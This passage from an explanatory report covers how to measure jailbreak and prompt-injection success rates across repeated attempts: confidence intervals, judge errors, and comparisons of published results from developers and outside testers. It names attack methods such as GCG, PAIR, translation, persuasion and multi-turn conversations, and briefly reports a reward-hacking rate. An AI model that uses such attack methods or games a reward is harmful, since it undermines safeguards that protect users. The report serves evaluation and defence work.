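None of these fixes brings p to exactly zero, and there is a theoretical argument that any p above zero is too high. For a fixed prompt, this follows from the any-of-k formula, because 1 − (1 − p)^k approaches 1 as k grows if p is positive. A stronger version of the argument is that some prompt will make the unwanted behaviour likely on a single attempt, so an attacker doesn't need many.

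The reasoning treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved writer and a badly behaved one, with a small weight α on the bad one. As the model reads a prompt, it adjusts the weights according to which writer would be more likely to have produced that text. If each sentence of the prompt is r times as likely to come from the bad writer, then after m sentences the odds of bad behaviour are

α / (1 − α) × r^m

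With α at one in a million and r = 10, six sentences bring the odds to about even and eight bring them to 100 to 1. If α is reduced to one in a billion, the attacker needs only three more sentences. If real models worked this way, training that only made bad behaviour rarer would offer little protection.

The argument depends on strong assumptions. A real model may not behave like a mixture with fixed parts. Training might teach the model to judge a user's text rather than use it as evidence about how to write. The attacker must also be able to find sentences that keep shifting the odds and send as many as needed. The argument shows that a suitable prompt exists within the mixture model, but it doesn't establish how long finding one would take.

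"Above zero" is also a very weak condition. The temperature formula gives every token some probability, so every possible text has a positive probability unless the decoder cuts off unlikely tokens. A harmful response with a probability of 10^−50 is harmless in practice if no prompt makes it more likely. Cutting off tokens can make the probability exactly zero for one prompt, but another prompt can bring the same tokens back above the cutoff.

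Schwinn's result is some evidence for the pessimistic side, because behaviour that was rare under ordinary attacks could be brought to 100%. But that attacker controlled the model's internal inputs, which users of a commercial service can't do. Filters outside the model can also block a response no matter how likely the model was to write it, and *Any-Depth Alignment* suggests that long harmful responses are easier to recognise than short ones.

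Developers can also limit the number of attempts. If a service reliably blocked an account after ten attempts at a harmful request, p could be as high as about 0.5% and the chance of at least one success would still be below 5%. That is ten times the p that 100 attempts would allow. An attacker with 100 accounts would have 1,000 attempts, though, so p would have to be about 0.005% or lower.

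## How many samples are enough, and what distorts the count?

A tester who can collect 1,000 responses could send 1,000 harmful prompts once each, 100 prompts ten times each, or ten prompts 100 times each. The best split depends on whether they want the mean rate across prompts or the rates for particular prompts.

The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its error over many repetitions of the test. In a large test, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, and contains the true value about 95% of the time.

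### More prompts or more responses?

The measured mean rate depends on luck in two ways, because a different set of prompts would have given a different answer, and so would different responses to the same prompts. For n prompts with m responses each,

variance of the mean rate = Var(p)/n + E[p(1 − p)]/(nm)

Var(p) measures how much p differs between prompts, and E[p(1 − p)] is the average randomness of a single response. The standard error is the square root of the total. Miller (2024) derives this split in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide from Anthropic, by treating the prompts as a random sample from a much larger pool.

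Suppose 100 prompts have a mean p of 0.1 and a Var(p) of 0.04. The average of p² is 0.04 + 0.1² = 0.05, so E[p(1 − p)] = 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. With one response per prompt, the standard error is 3.0 percentage points. Ten responses per prompt reduce it to 2.1, but more responses can't bring it below 2.0, because only adding prompts shrinks the first term.

The table shows what 1,000 responses buy under the same assumptions.

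| Prompts | Responses to each | Standard error of the mean rate | Chance of seeing a given prompt fail if its p is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.9 points | 1% |
| 100 | 10 | 2.1 points | 10% |
| 10 | 100 | 6.4 points | 63% |

Testing more prompts makes the estimate of the mean rate more precise, while sampling more responses per prompt reveals rare failures. Measuring the any-of-k rate requires at least k responses to each prompt. The computation needed to produce prompts also matters, since a full GCG run takes as much as generating about 23,000 responses.

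Miller advises adding responses per prompt until the variance from sampling them is small compared with the variance between prompts. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two responses per prompt cut the total variance by a third relative to one, and four cut it by half, but no number of responses can cut it by more than two-thirds.

Pooling all the responses and treating them as independent understates the standard error unless every prompt has the same p. With 100 prompts and ten responses each, pooling gives a standard error of 0.9 points when the true figure is 2.1. Monteuuis and colleagues pool their five seeds per prompt in this way.

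Sometimes the tester cares only about the prompts on the list, as when a developer checks whether a fix still stops 100 known jailbreaks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this to a driving test with published questions. The first term then disappears, and the standard error with ten responses per prompt is only 0.7 points, but the result applies only to those prompts.

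Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce noise. Miller gives an example in which each question has two possible one-token answers, and p, the probability of a correct answer, varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Greedy decoding turns every p above one half into 1 and every p below it into 0, which triples Var(p) from 1/12 to 1/4. Drawing more samples per question averages out the randomness of sampling but doesn't reduce this extra spread. If p instead varies evenly between 1/3 and 1, greedy decoding also raises the mean score from 67% to 75%.

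### Intervals for small tests

Most jailbreak tests are small. Beyer and colleagues report in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that common datasets hold 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that some studies use only 40 or 50. Even with 150 prompts, an attack that succeeds on 75 has a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for its success rate.

Beyer and colleagues rechecked OpenAI's published claim that o1 refused more harmful requests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and wrongly refused fewer harmless ones. They estimated from the pixels of a chart that, on a public set of 250 harmless questions, o1 handled 232 correctly and Claude 222. Two equally good models would show a gap that large about 12% of the time, so the public data don't establish that o1 wrongly refuses fewer harmless requests. OpenAI also had larger internal datasets, and Beyer and colleagues accept its overall conclusion.

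They also give the case for small datasets, that attacks are expensive to run and 50 prompts are enough to reveal a large effect. That seems fair for showing that an attack works at all, but it is a weak defence of ranking attacks that differ by a few points.

The usual interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, works badly in small tests. With no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests in which they knew the true rate. With 100 questions, intervals labelled 95% contained the truth only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian interval that performs about as well. If r is the measured rate, N is the number of independent results and z is 1.96, the Wilson interval is

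[ r + z²/(2N) ± z · √( r(1 − r)/N + z²/(4N²) ) ] / (1 + z²/N)

If there are no failures in 100 results, the 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate runs from 0% to 3.7%. *Breaking the Assumptions*, a 2026 audit of jailbreak defences, uses Wilson intervals because several of its rates are close to 0% or 100%.

A shortcut called the rule of three also covers the case of no failures. If p is the chance that one response is harmful, N harmless responses in a row have probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is close to 3/N. So 300 harmless responses let a tester say with 95% confidence that p is below about 1%. (The Wilson interval's upper end is slightly higher, at 1.3%, because it allows for error in both directions.)

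| Claim about one prompt | Harmless responses needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| p is below 1% | about 300 |
| p is below 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| p is below 0.05% | about 6,000 |
| p is below 1 in 200,000 | about 600,000 |

The last two rows are the targets from the discussion of fixes, which keep an attacker's chance of success below 5% over 100 and 10,000 attempts. A single harmful response raises the bound to about 4.7/N, so a tester who gets one in 300 samples can claim only that p is below 1.6%.

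The bound applies to whatever the tester sampled at random. It covers a single prompt's failure rate if all 300 responses come from that prompt, and the mean failure rate across prompts if they come from 300 randomly chosen prompts. It covers neither if the tester draws ten responses from each of 30 prompts. Suppose 5% of prompts fail every time and the rest never do. A random set of 30 prompts will include none of the failing ones 21% of the time, and the tester will then see 300 harmless responses even though the mean failure rate is 5%.

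The same reasoning shows how many harmful responses a tester needs to establish that an attack works on most samples. A formula for unanimous votes in *Breaking the Assumptions* implies that, if every response is harmful, the tester needs at least six to put the lower end of a 95% interval above one half. If one response is harmless, the tester needs eight harmful responses out of nine.

### Related prompts

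Jailbreak datasets often contain many versions of the same request. For example, the 10,329 prompts that Angell and colleagues used came from only 313 requests. If each request has ten versions that always succeed or fail together, 1,000 prompts give as much information as 100 prompts from different requests.

Clustered standard errors correct for this. The tester puts related prompts in one group and adds a term to the usual variance:

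(1/n²) · Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄), summed over all pairs of different prompts in the same group

Here s_i is the score of prompt i and s̄ is the overall average. The sum is large when prompts in a group tend to score above or below average together. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On another reading test it made almost no difference, so a tester can't guess its size in advance. The correction also needs a reasonable number of groups, since Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals were still unreliable on small datasets.

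### Comparing a model before and after a fix

A developer who tests a fix should send the same prompts to both versions of the model and analyse the change in each prompt's rate. A prompt that was unusually hard to refuse before the fix will probably be hard to refuse afterwards, and subtraction removes that shared difficulty. The variance of the average change is

Var(p_before − p_after)/n + (E[p(1 − p)] before + E[p(1 − p)] after)/(nm)

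Suppose the fix halves p for each of the 100 prompts in the earlier example, so the mean rate drops from 10% to 5%. The table shows how large a measured drop must be for its 95% interval to exclude zero.

| Responses per prompt | Different prompts before and after | Same prompts, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 points | 6.1 points |
| 10 | 4.8 points | 2.7 points |

The real drop is five points. The developer will usually miss it with one response per prompt, with or without pairing, but will usually detect it with ten responses per prompt and pairing.

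Wang found the same pattern on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions. Two models had to differ by about 12 points for the gap to be significant. Pairing alone, or averaging over several answers alone, lowered this to 8 points, and using both lowered it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data come from mathematics and programming, so the gains in safety tests may differ.

A developer can also work out the size of a test beforehand. For an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size δ, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, Miller's formula gives

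n = 7.85 × [Var(p_before − p_after) + (E[p(1 − p)] before + E[p(1 − p)] after)/m] / δ²

Detecting the five-point drop takes about 306 prompts with one response each, or 59 prompts with ten each. The second plan uses nearly twice as many responses, but it could still cost less if prompts are expensive to make.

Many published tests, including those in *Breaking the Assumptions*, ignore pairing. Beyer and colleagues also treated o1 and Claude as if they had answered different questions, so a paired test might have shown a clearer gap between the two models.

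### Judge errors add up

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent. After 100 responses per request, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, of requests. Nguyen and colleagues give 39.5% for 50 responses. The same judge would raise the mean failure rate per response by only one percentage point, so it could be accurate enough for estimating that rate but useless for counting requests with at least one failure.

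A tester who knows the judge's two error rates can correct the mean rate by rearranging the earlier formula:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 1% of harmless ones, a measured rate of 3% implies a true rate of about 2.2%. The any-of-k rate has no equally simple correction, because it depends on how the judge's mistakes are distributed across requests. If every response is harmless and the false alarms are independent, 63% of requests will appear to fail at least once in 100 samples. Far fewer will appear to fail if all the false alarms fall on a few strangely worded requests.

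Beyer and colleagues recommend checking the judge by hand, on perhaps 100 responses, for each new attack or defence. This would expose a very bad judge, but 100 responses are too few to validate one for repeated sampling. By the rule of three, 100 harmless responses without a false alarm show only that the false-positive rate is below 3%. A judge with a 3% rate would wrongly mark 95% of requests as broken if it scored 100 harmless responses to each. To keep that share below 5%, the rate has to be about 0.05%, and showing this by hand would mean reading 6,000 harmless responses without finding a false alarm.

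It takes less work to read every response that the judge flags, as Hughes and colleagues did for Best-of-N. With 100 safe requests and 100 responses to each, a judge with a 1% error rate raises about 100 false alarms. Reading the flagged responses removes these false alarms from the count, but it doesn't find the harmful responses that the judge missed.

Judges also err more on some attacks and models than on others. Beyer and colleagues scored 5.3 million responses with two popular judges, StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25 points for some attacks and 24 points for some models. In the o1 comparison, the automatic judge put o1's refusal rate at about 88% and Claude's at 79%, a statistically significant difference. When people checked the responses, the rates were 92% and 90%, and the difference was no longer significant.

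Researchers disagree about whether repeated sampling makes the distortion from false positives worse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* concludes that Best-of-N benefits disproportionately from false positives. Beyer and colleagues found that false positives often affected any-of-k rates less than rates based on single greedy responses. The difference may come from when the sampling stops. If an attack stops at the first flagged response, each success rests on one verdict, whereas most of the requests that Beyer and colleagues counted as broken had several flagged responses.

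### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues give the most detailed recent example of how these choices change results. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using the same 50 harmful requests for each model, which makes 150 cases per attack. They scored the responses with the three methods already mentioned: the refusal-phrase rule, the classifier from Huang and colleagues, and a larger Qwen3 model given the StrongREJECT scoring instructions. The table averages their results over the three target models.

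| Attack | Responses scored per request | Refusal-phrase rule | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 3 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 5 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (fictional framing) | 1 | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 1 | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 1 | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
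| Persuasion | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples of harmful answers | 1 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 1 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranks first under two of the methods and last under the third. No method is always the strictest, because the classifier counts no successes for DeepInception while the Qwen3 judge counts 56 out of 150. Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement doesn't show which judge is wrong, since judges may define success differently. For translation, though, the low figure is much closer to the truth, since most of the Vicuna responses they read only translated the request back into English.

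Nobody has checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels for this task, and the same model wrote the persuasion prompts and guided PAIR's search. That overlap might partly explain why persuasion ranks first under this judge. Persuasion also had five responses per request, while DeepInception and AutoDAN had one.

On Vicuna, new response limits raised DeepInception's success rate from 32% to 66% and lowered the rewriting attack's from 64% to 16%. Luck in the choice of requests probably doesn't explain this reversal, because the two attacks' Wilson intervals don't overlap in either test. With 50 requests, the original test's intervals are 21% to 46% for DeepInception and 50% to 76% for rewriting, and the revised test's are 52% to 78% and 8% to 29%. The experiment still can't separate the effect of the rewriting attack's smaller budget from that of its changed search structure.

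When Llama 2 answered each unchanged request 100 times, the refusal-phrase rule counted at least one answer as a failure for 100% of requests, and the Qwen3 judge did so for 50%. The judge would reach 50% by wrongly flagging 0.7% of harmless answers, even if Llama 2 had never given a harmful one. The informal human estimate of about 42% is therefore important evidence that most of the failures the judge found were real.

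Nguyen and colleagues don't claim statistical significance for any of these differences. They ran each experiment once, on 50 requests and three small models. The gap between 96.0% and 2.7% is far too large to be luck, but smaller gaps in the table, such as 20.7% against 22.7%, shouldn't be used for ranking.

### Stopping at the first success

Many attacks stop attempting a request as soon as the judge flags a response. This saves computation and doesn't bias the any-of-k rate, provided the attack would otherwise have continued to k attempts. However, it makes other rates hard to recover.

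A tester who stops at the first harmful response and estimates p as one divided by the number of attempts will overestimate it on average. If the true p is 10%, the estimate averages 26%, because a success on the first attempt counts as 100%. Pooling these results across prompts, by dividing total successes by total attempts, underestimates the mean rate when prompts differ. If half the prompts have a p of 50% and half have a p of 5%, the mean rate is 27.5%, but the pooled figure is about 9%, because the hard prompts use up most of the attempts.

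With early stopping, the first judge also determines which responses a stricter judge or a human reviewer sees, and this may be why some of the Best-of-N curves levelled off. Drawing a fixed number of responses and saving them all avoids both problems.

### Reporting the best of many settings

Maple and colleagues, who tested PAIR and bijection learning under many settings, propose two measures to publish beside the best result. Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one setting works. The variant sensitivity measure is

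(best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate

This measure is 0 if all settings work equally well and close to 1 if only one works. On Mistral 7B, it was 0.43 for PAIR and 0.80 for bijection learning. The paper still recommends keeping the best result, because it shows what a well-prepared attacker can do.

The sensitivity measure depends on which settings researchers include. Bijection learning disguises a request with a code, and one parameter sets how many letters the code leaves unchanged. In the six settings that left all 26 letters unchanged, the mean success rate on Mistral was 65.7%. Counting only those settings would reduce the sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.19.

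The attack worked best on all three models when its code disguised nothing, by the paper's definitions. The 81% headline figure for Mistral may mostly reflect how readily that model answers plain requests. Sending the unchanged requests with the same number of attempts would show whether it does.

Union coverage also rises because each added setting adds more samples. With one round of PAIR on Mistral, three templates succeeded on 17%, 19% and 24% of requests, and at least one of them succeeded on 48%. Three runs of the best template alone would reach 56% if it had the same 24% chance of succeeding on every request, but would stay at 24% if it succeeded on the same requests every time. The measured 48% is between these two figures, so we can't tell from it how much using different templates helped.

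### A worked report

Researchers rarely report enough detail for a reader to make these checks. According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, a post on a statistics blog, only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test, and published error bars are often not clearly labeled.

The template below draws on the records that Nguyen and colleagues ask for and on recommendations from Beyer, Maple and Miller. Its results are invented and continue the example of a fix that halves every prompt's p, now with 200 prompts and 50 responses per prompt. Brackets show 95% intervals.

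| Item | Worked entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How much does the fix help against someone who can try each prompt 50 times? |
| Definition of success | The response gives specific, usable help. Refusals, translations and vague answers don't count. |
| Requests | 200 chosen at random from a named public list, without near-duplicates; full list published |
| Model | Exact versions before and after the fix, system prompt, temperature 1, length limit, seeds and dates |
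| Attack | One fixed prompt per request. The team tried six settings on 50 other requests, got mean rates of 2% to 12%, and kept the best setting. |
| Budget | 50 responses per prompt for each version, with no early stopping; 20,000 responses in all |
| Judge | Named model at temperature zero. People read all 1,700 flagged responses and confirmed 1,500. They also read 300 random unflagged ones and found none harmful. |
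| Mean rate | 10.0% before (7.2 to 12.8), 5.0% after (3.6 to 6.4); paired change −5.0 points (−6.5 to −3.5) |
| Any-of-50 rate | 41% before (34 to 48), 36% after (30 to 43); paired change −5.0 points (−9.5 to −0.5) |
| Prompts harmful on more than half of responses | 14 of 200 before, 1 of 200 after |
| Unchanged requests, before the fix | 50 responses each: mean rate 1%, any-of-50 rate 12% |
| Not tested | Other attacks, other languages, and attackers who adapt to the fix |

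The fix halved the mean rate, but that overstates the protection against an attacker who can try 50 times, because the any-of-50 rate fell only from 41% to 36%. The fix did almost eliminate the reliable jailbreaks, which matters most when an attacker gets one try. The 128 prompts that never failed after the fix aren't necessarily safe, because 50 harmless responses show only that a prompt's p is below about 6%.

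## How do developers and outside testers report repeated attempts?

Most safety figures published in 2026 can't be compared, because developers and outside testers allow different numbers of attempts and count successes differently. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, is one example. Anthropic measured a 31.5% success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser, VentureBeat reports. The security company Gray Swan measured 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's figure is the share of individual attempts that worked with the product's safeguards off, while Gray Swan's is the rate of compromise within 15 attacks.

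### What system cards count

A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and safety tests. VentureBeat compared what four developers had disclosed about prompt injection by spring 2026 and found no common standard. The table shows three of them. (Newer models have since replaced all of these.)

| Model and setting | Attempts | Does the attacker adapt? | Published result |
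|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | One | Yes | 7.03% succeed without safeguards, 2.09% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | Ten in each of 129 environments | Yes | 31.5% of attempts succeed without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
| GPT-5.5, connected apps | One score, with no breakdown by attempts | No, known attacks only | Robustness score of 0.963 |
| Gemini 3 | None given | None given | No rate |

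Meta, the fourth developer, tested its protective filters on a public benchmark rather than testing a model in a product.

Anthropic gives the most detail. For the browser tests, it published both the share of attempts that succeeded (a mean rate) and the share of environments where at least one of ten attempts did (an any-of-10 rate). The difference matters even when the rates are low. Ten attempts in each of 129 environments make 1,290, so a mean rate of 0.5% is six or seven successes. If they all came from one environment, the any-of-10 rate would be 0.8%, but if each came from a different one, it could be as high as 5.4%.

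With safeguards on and the model's step-by-step reasoning off, no attempt succeeded in any of the 129 environments. By the rule of three, the true any-of-10 rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, if those environments are a random sample of the places where people use the browser agent. VentureBeat's comparison has no row for confidence intervals, so a buyer who relies on it won't see this uncertainty.

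Anthropic also reports how success grows with more attempts. An earlier VentureBeat article gives figures from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, which operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% with 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate at 200 attempts was 57.1%. Even without safeguards, all 200 attempts failed on about a fifth of the test cases, so, as with Best-of-N, some cases were much harder to break than others.

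OpenAI instead reports a robustness score, where higher is better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking. Those scores correspond to attack success rates of 3.7% and 0.2%, so the failure rate rose about 18-fold, which is easy to miss when comparing the scores. The score also covers only known attacks, and a developer can train a model to resist those without making it much safer against new ones.

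Readers can misinterpret a success rate even when the number of attempts is printed beside it. In a summary of the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5, the agency Digital Applied (2026) gives a success rate of 0.41% for coding, labels it "200 attempts/scenario", and compares it with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The 2.09% is a single-attempt rate, so the 0.41% is probably one too, averaged over 200 attempts. A reader could mistake it for the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. If each attempt had a 0.41% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed in about 56% of scenarios.

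### FAR.AI's test for reusable jailbreaks

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, asks how much it costs to find an attack that works on most requests of a given kind. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four flagship models in June and July 2026. They built attacks by combining techniques from a set of 67, mostly adapted from public sources. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500.

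The researchers call an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain has 72 requests, so an attack needs at least 54 successes. To save computation, they first tried every attack on eight requests per domain and kept those that succeeded on at least four. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, kept those that succeeded on at least 12, and ran these on all 72.

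| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The researchers publish 95% Wilson intervals for these counts. For random attacks, the intervals are about 5.0% to 8.0% for Grok and 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini, so chance in the selection of attacks is unlikely to explain the difference between the two models.

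The announcement *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a universal jailbreak as a reusable key and "not a lucky one-off". Such a jailbreak does work across different requests, but FAR.AI didn't test whether the same prompt works each time it is sent. Timm and colleagues describe repeated sampling only for requests sent without an attack. Their results would therefore look the same for an attack that succeeds 80% of the time on every request and one that always succeeds on 80% of requests and never on the rest.

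The 75% rule also excludes attacks that would be useful to someone who can retry. An attack that works half the time on every request would have almost no chance of reaching 54 successes out of 72. But someone who sent each request three times would get at least one harmful answer to 87.5% of them. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore don't rule out attacks that work some of the time.

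The researchers sent each unchanged request ten times and counted it as answered if any response was harmful. Grok answered 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol one each, and Claude none. The unchanged requests got more attempts than the attack, whereas published comparisons often do the reverse, and this makes the evidence against Grok and Gemini stronger. The companies' filters sometimes blocked a request on one try and let it through on another, so p depends on random behaviour in the filters as well as in the model.

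### How the judge changes the 75% rule

Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels on 600 responses. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed some jailbreaks as a result, but the effect on a 75% threshold is larger than it might seem. Using the correction formula from the discussion of judge errors, a measured rate of 75% corresponds to a true rate of

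(0.75 − 0.023) / (0.764 − 0.023) = 98%

If the judge's errors were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on almost every request to pass the test. The problem is worst in biology, where the judge missed a third of harmful responses, so even an attack that always worked would score about 67% on average and usually fail.

No attack on any of the four models qualified in biology. The companies' filters are a more likely explanation than the judge's errors, since the filters blocked most of the unchanged biology requests to all four models. The judge's errors also can't affect every attack equally, because ten expert-guided attacks qualified in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of qualifying attacks in biology is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

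### What the dollar figures mean

The headline cost is the amount FAR.AI spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker would spend to find just one. They assume that the attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, discards those that succeed on fewer than half, and confirms the rest on 103. That is enough to distinguish a true success rate of 85% from one of 75%. The estimate is roughly

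price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

with a correction for attacks that are near-copies of each other.

The two methods give the same ranking of models but different weak points for Grok. Cyber was Grok's cheapest domain by average cost, at $24. It was the most expensive of the four domains where Grok failed by the estimated cost of finding a single jailbreak, at $206, while chemistry was the cheapest, at $102. Timm and colleagues advise treating the figures as a relative comparison, because a real attacker may not have FAR.AI's software.

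The figure of more than $14,000 comes from the rule of three. Because none of the attacks worked, the researchers calculated the cost as if about three had. The result is a lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by the same search through the same kinds of attack. It doesn't cover attacks that adapt to the model's refusals, which FAR.AI left out because they cost too much to run at this scale.

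The announcement overstates the result for Grok. According to the announcement, $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information "across every domain we tested". In the full report, an attack counts if it reaches 75% in just one domain, and no attack reached 75% in biology on Grok 4.5.

FAR.AI also set a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which no known or easily found attack of these kinds should reliably get practical help from a model. A model can therefore meet the standard and still sometimes give harmful answers.

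Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute measures how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak by how long it takes. In a talk summarised in *State of Jailbreaks*, he reported that finding one took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Like FAR.AI's cost, this measures how hard an attack is to find, not how often it works afterwards.

### Does a conversation do better than a single prompt?

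Cisco's AI threat intelligence team compared single prompts with conversations, in which an attacker can rephrase a request or build up to it gradually. The team tested 15 commercial models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks across more than 1,400 conversations, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*.

Gemini 3 Pro's attack success rate rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in conversation. GPT-5.4's rate rose about ninefold to nearly 25%, and the Claude models' rates rose from low single digits to between 11% and 16%. Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off had the highest rate in conversation, at 88%. Turning reasoning on cut that rate by more than 40 percentage points.

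A conversation gives the attacker several chances, so some of the increase could come from extra attempts alone. If every request to Gemini had the same 18% chance of success on each try, five independent tries would succeed on 63% of requests and seven on 75%. GPT-5.4's single-prompt success rate was a little under 3%, and at that rate ten tries would succeed on about 25% of requests. Actual repetition would probably succeed somewhat less often, because some requests are harder than others, but it could still account for much of the gap.

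Retrying can't explain all of Cisco's results. Attacks on Amazon's three Nova models succeeded less often in conversations than with single prompts, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest conversation success rate of any model, at about 8%. If a conversation were only a series of retries of the same prompt, its success rate couldn't be lower than that of one try. The difference may come from the attacks, because the techniques that worked best in single prompts weren't the ones Cisco used in conversations.

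The conversation results are also less precise. With about 95 conversations per model, a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus ten points if each conversation counted once. Cisco's chart shows approximate 95% intervals for both kinds of test, which is more than many published comparisons offer.

A fairer test would give both methods the same number of calls to the target model. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) does roughly this. It limits conversation attacks to five turns and PAIR, which rewrites a single prompt after each failure, to five queries. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that one conversation attack may beat another because of better prompts, a better strategy for when to retry, or "simply a larger search budget".

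Some evidence suggests that adapting an attack matters more than the number of attempts. In a June 2026 test of leading models, the Italian institute AI4I (2026) found that attacks that rewrote a prompt after refusals usually succeeded within the first one or two rewrites, and further rewrites added little. Fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time across about 50,000 attempts against each model. If that pattern holds more widely, Cisco's gap probably reflects more than repetition. But the rewriting attacks may also have started with better prompts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapting either.

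Help Net Security reports that the US standards agency's AI risk framework and Article 15 of the EU AI Act both call for testing against attacks, but that neither specifies whether testers should use single prompts or conversations.

### A severity score for jailbreaks

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a framework for rating cyber jailbreaks in autumn 2026. Testers give a jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3, as Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains:

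- Capability gain is how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools.
- Capability scope is the range of tasks it works for.
- Ease of deployment is how easily someone can use it.
- Ease of discovery is how easily others can find it.

Capability gain matters most under this framework, because a jailbreak that provides no new capability doesn't count as serious. The Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the framework before then.

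Repeatability seems to count only indirectly. In *Explained*, Kumari describes ease of discovery as including how easily others can reproduce the technique, but mentions no minimum success rate or number of attempts. Anthropic published an early draft of a similar framework before the Forum's release. The Spanish security blog El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026) interprets one of that framework's scores as separating jailbreaks that need an expert from those that someone can turn into a reliable tool.

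A jailbreak's success rate matters when attempts are limited, and it matters to the developer who receives the report. There is still a case for leaving it out, since an attacker with a script can easily retry a jailbreak that works 5% of the time. But a colleague who tries the same jailbreak ten times will see only refusals about 60% of the time and may dismiss it. Reporting the number of successes and attempts would prevent this, whatever the severity score.

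### Competitions and a public tracker

Gray Swan also runs public competitions, which produce another kind of success rate. In a 2025 contest with the UK's AI Security Institute, entrants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times (Gray Swan, 2025). This 3.4% rate isn't the success probability of any particular prompt, because entrants choose their targets and change their approach when something fails. It is also a poor measure of how many weaknesses they found. The contest covered 44 harmful behaviours, so if the successes had been spread evenly, entrants would have made each model perform each behaviour about 64 times.

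In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks, 12 of which it developed with the chipmaker Nvidia. The company pays for these evaluations itself and publishes the results for others to check.

Gray Swan ran a benchmark that measures reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. iAfrica reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this at a rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios. Since 0.8% of 25 is less than one scenario, Gray Swan must have run the scenarios more than once. If each run is scored pass or fail, the figure implies at least five runs per scenario.

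iAfrica reports prompt injection compromise rates within 15 attacks of 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If these rates measure how often at least one of the 15 attacks succeeds, and every attack on a given model has the same chance of success, then a single attack would succeed about 0.16% of the time against Gemini and 17% against Nemotron. Both models look much safer on one attack than on 15, and the ratio of Nemotron's rate to Gemini's is more than 100 for one attack, compared with about 40 for 15.

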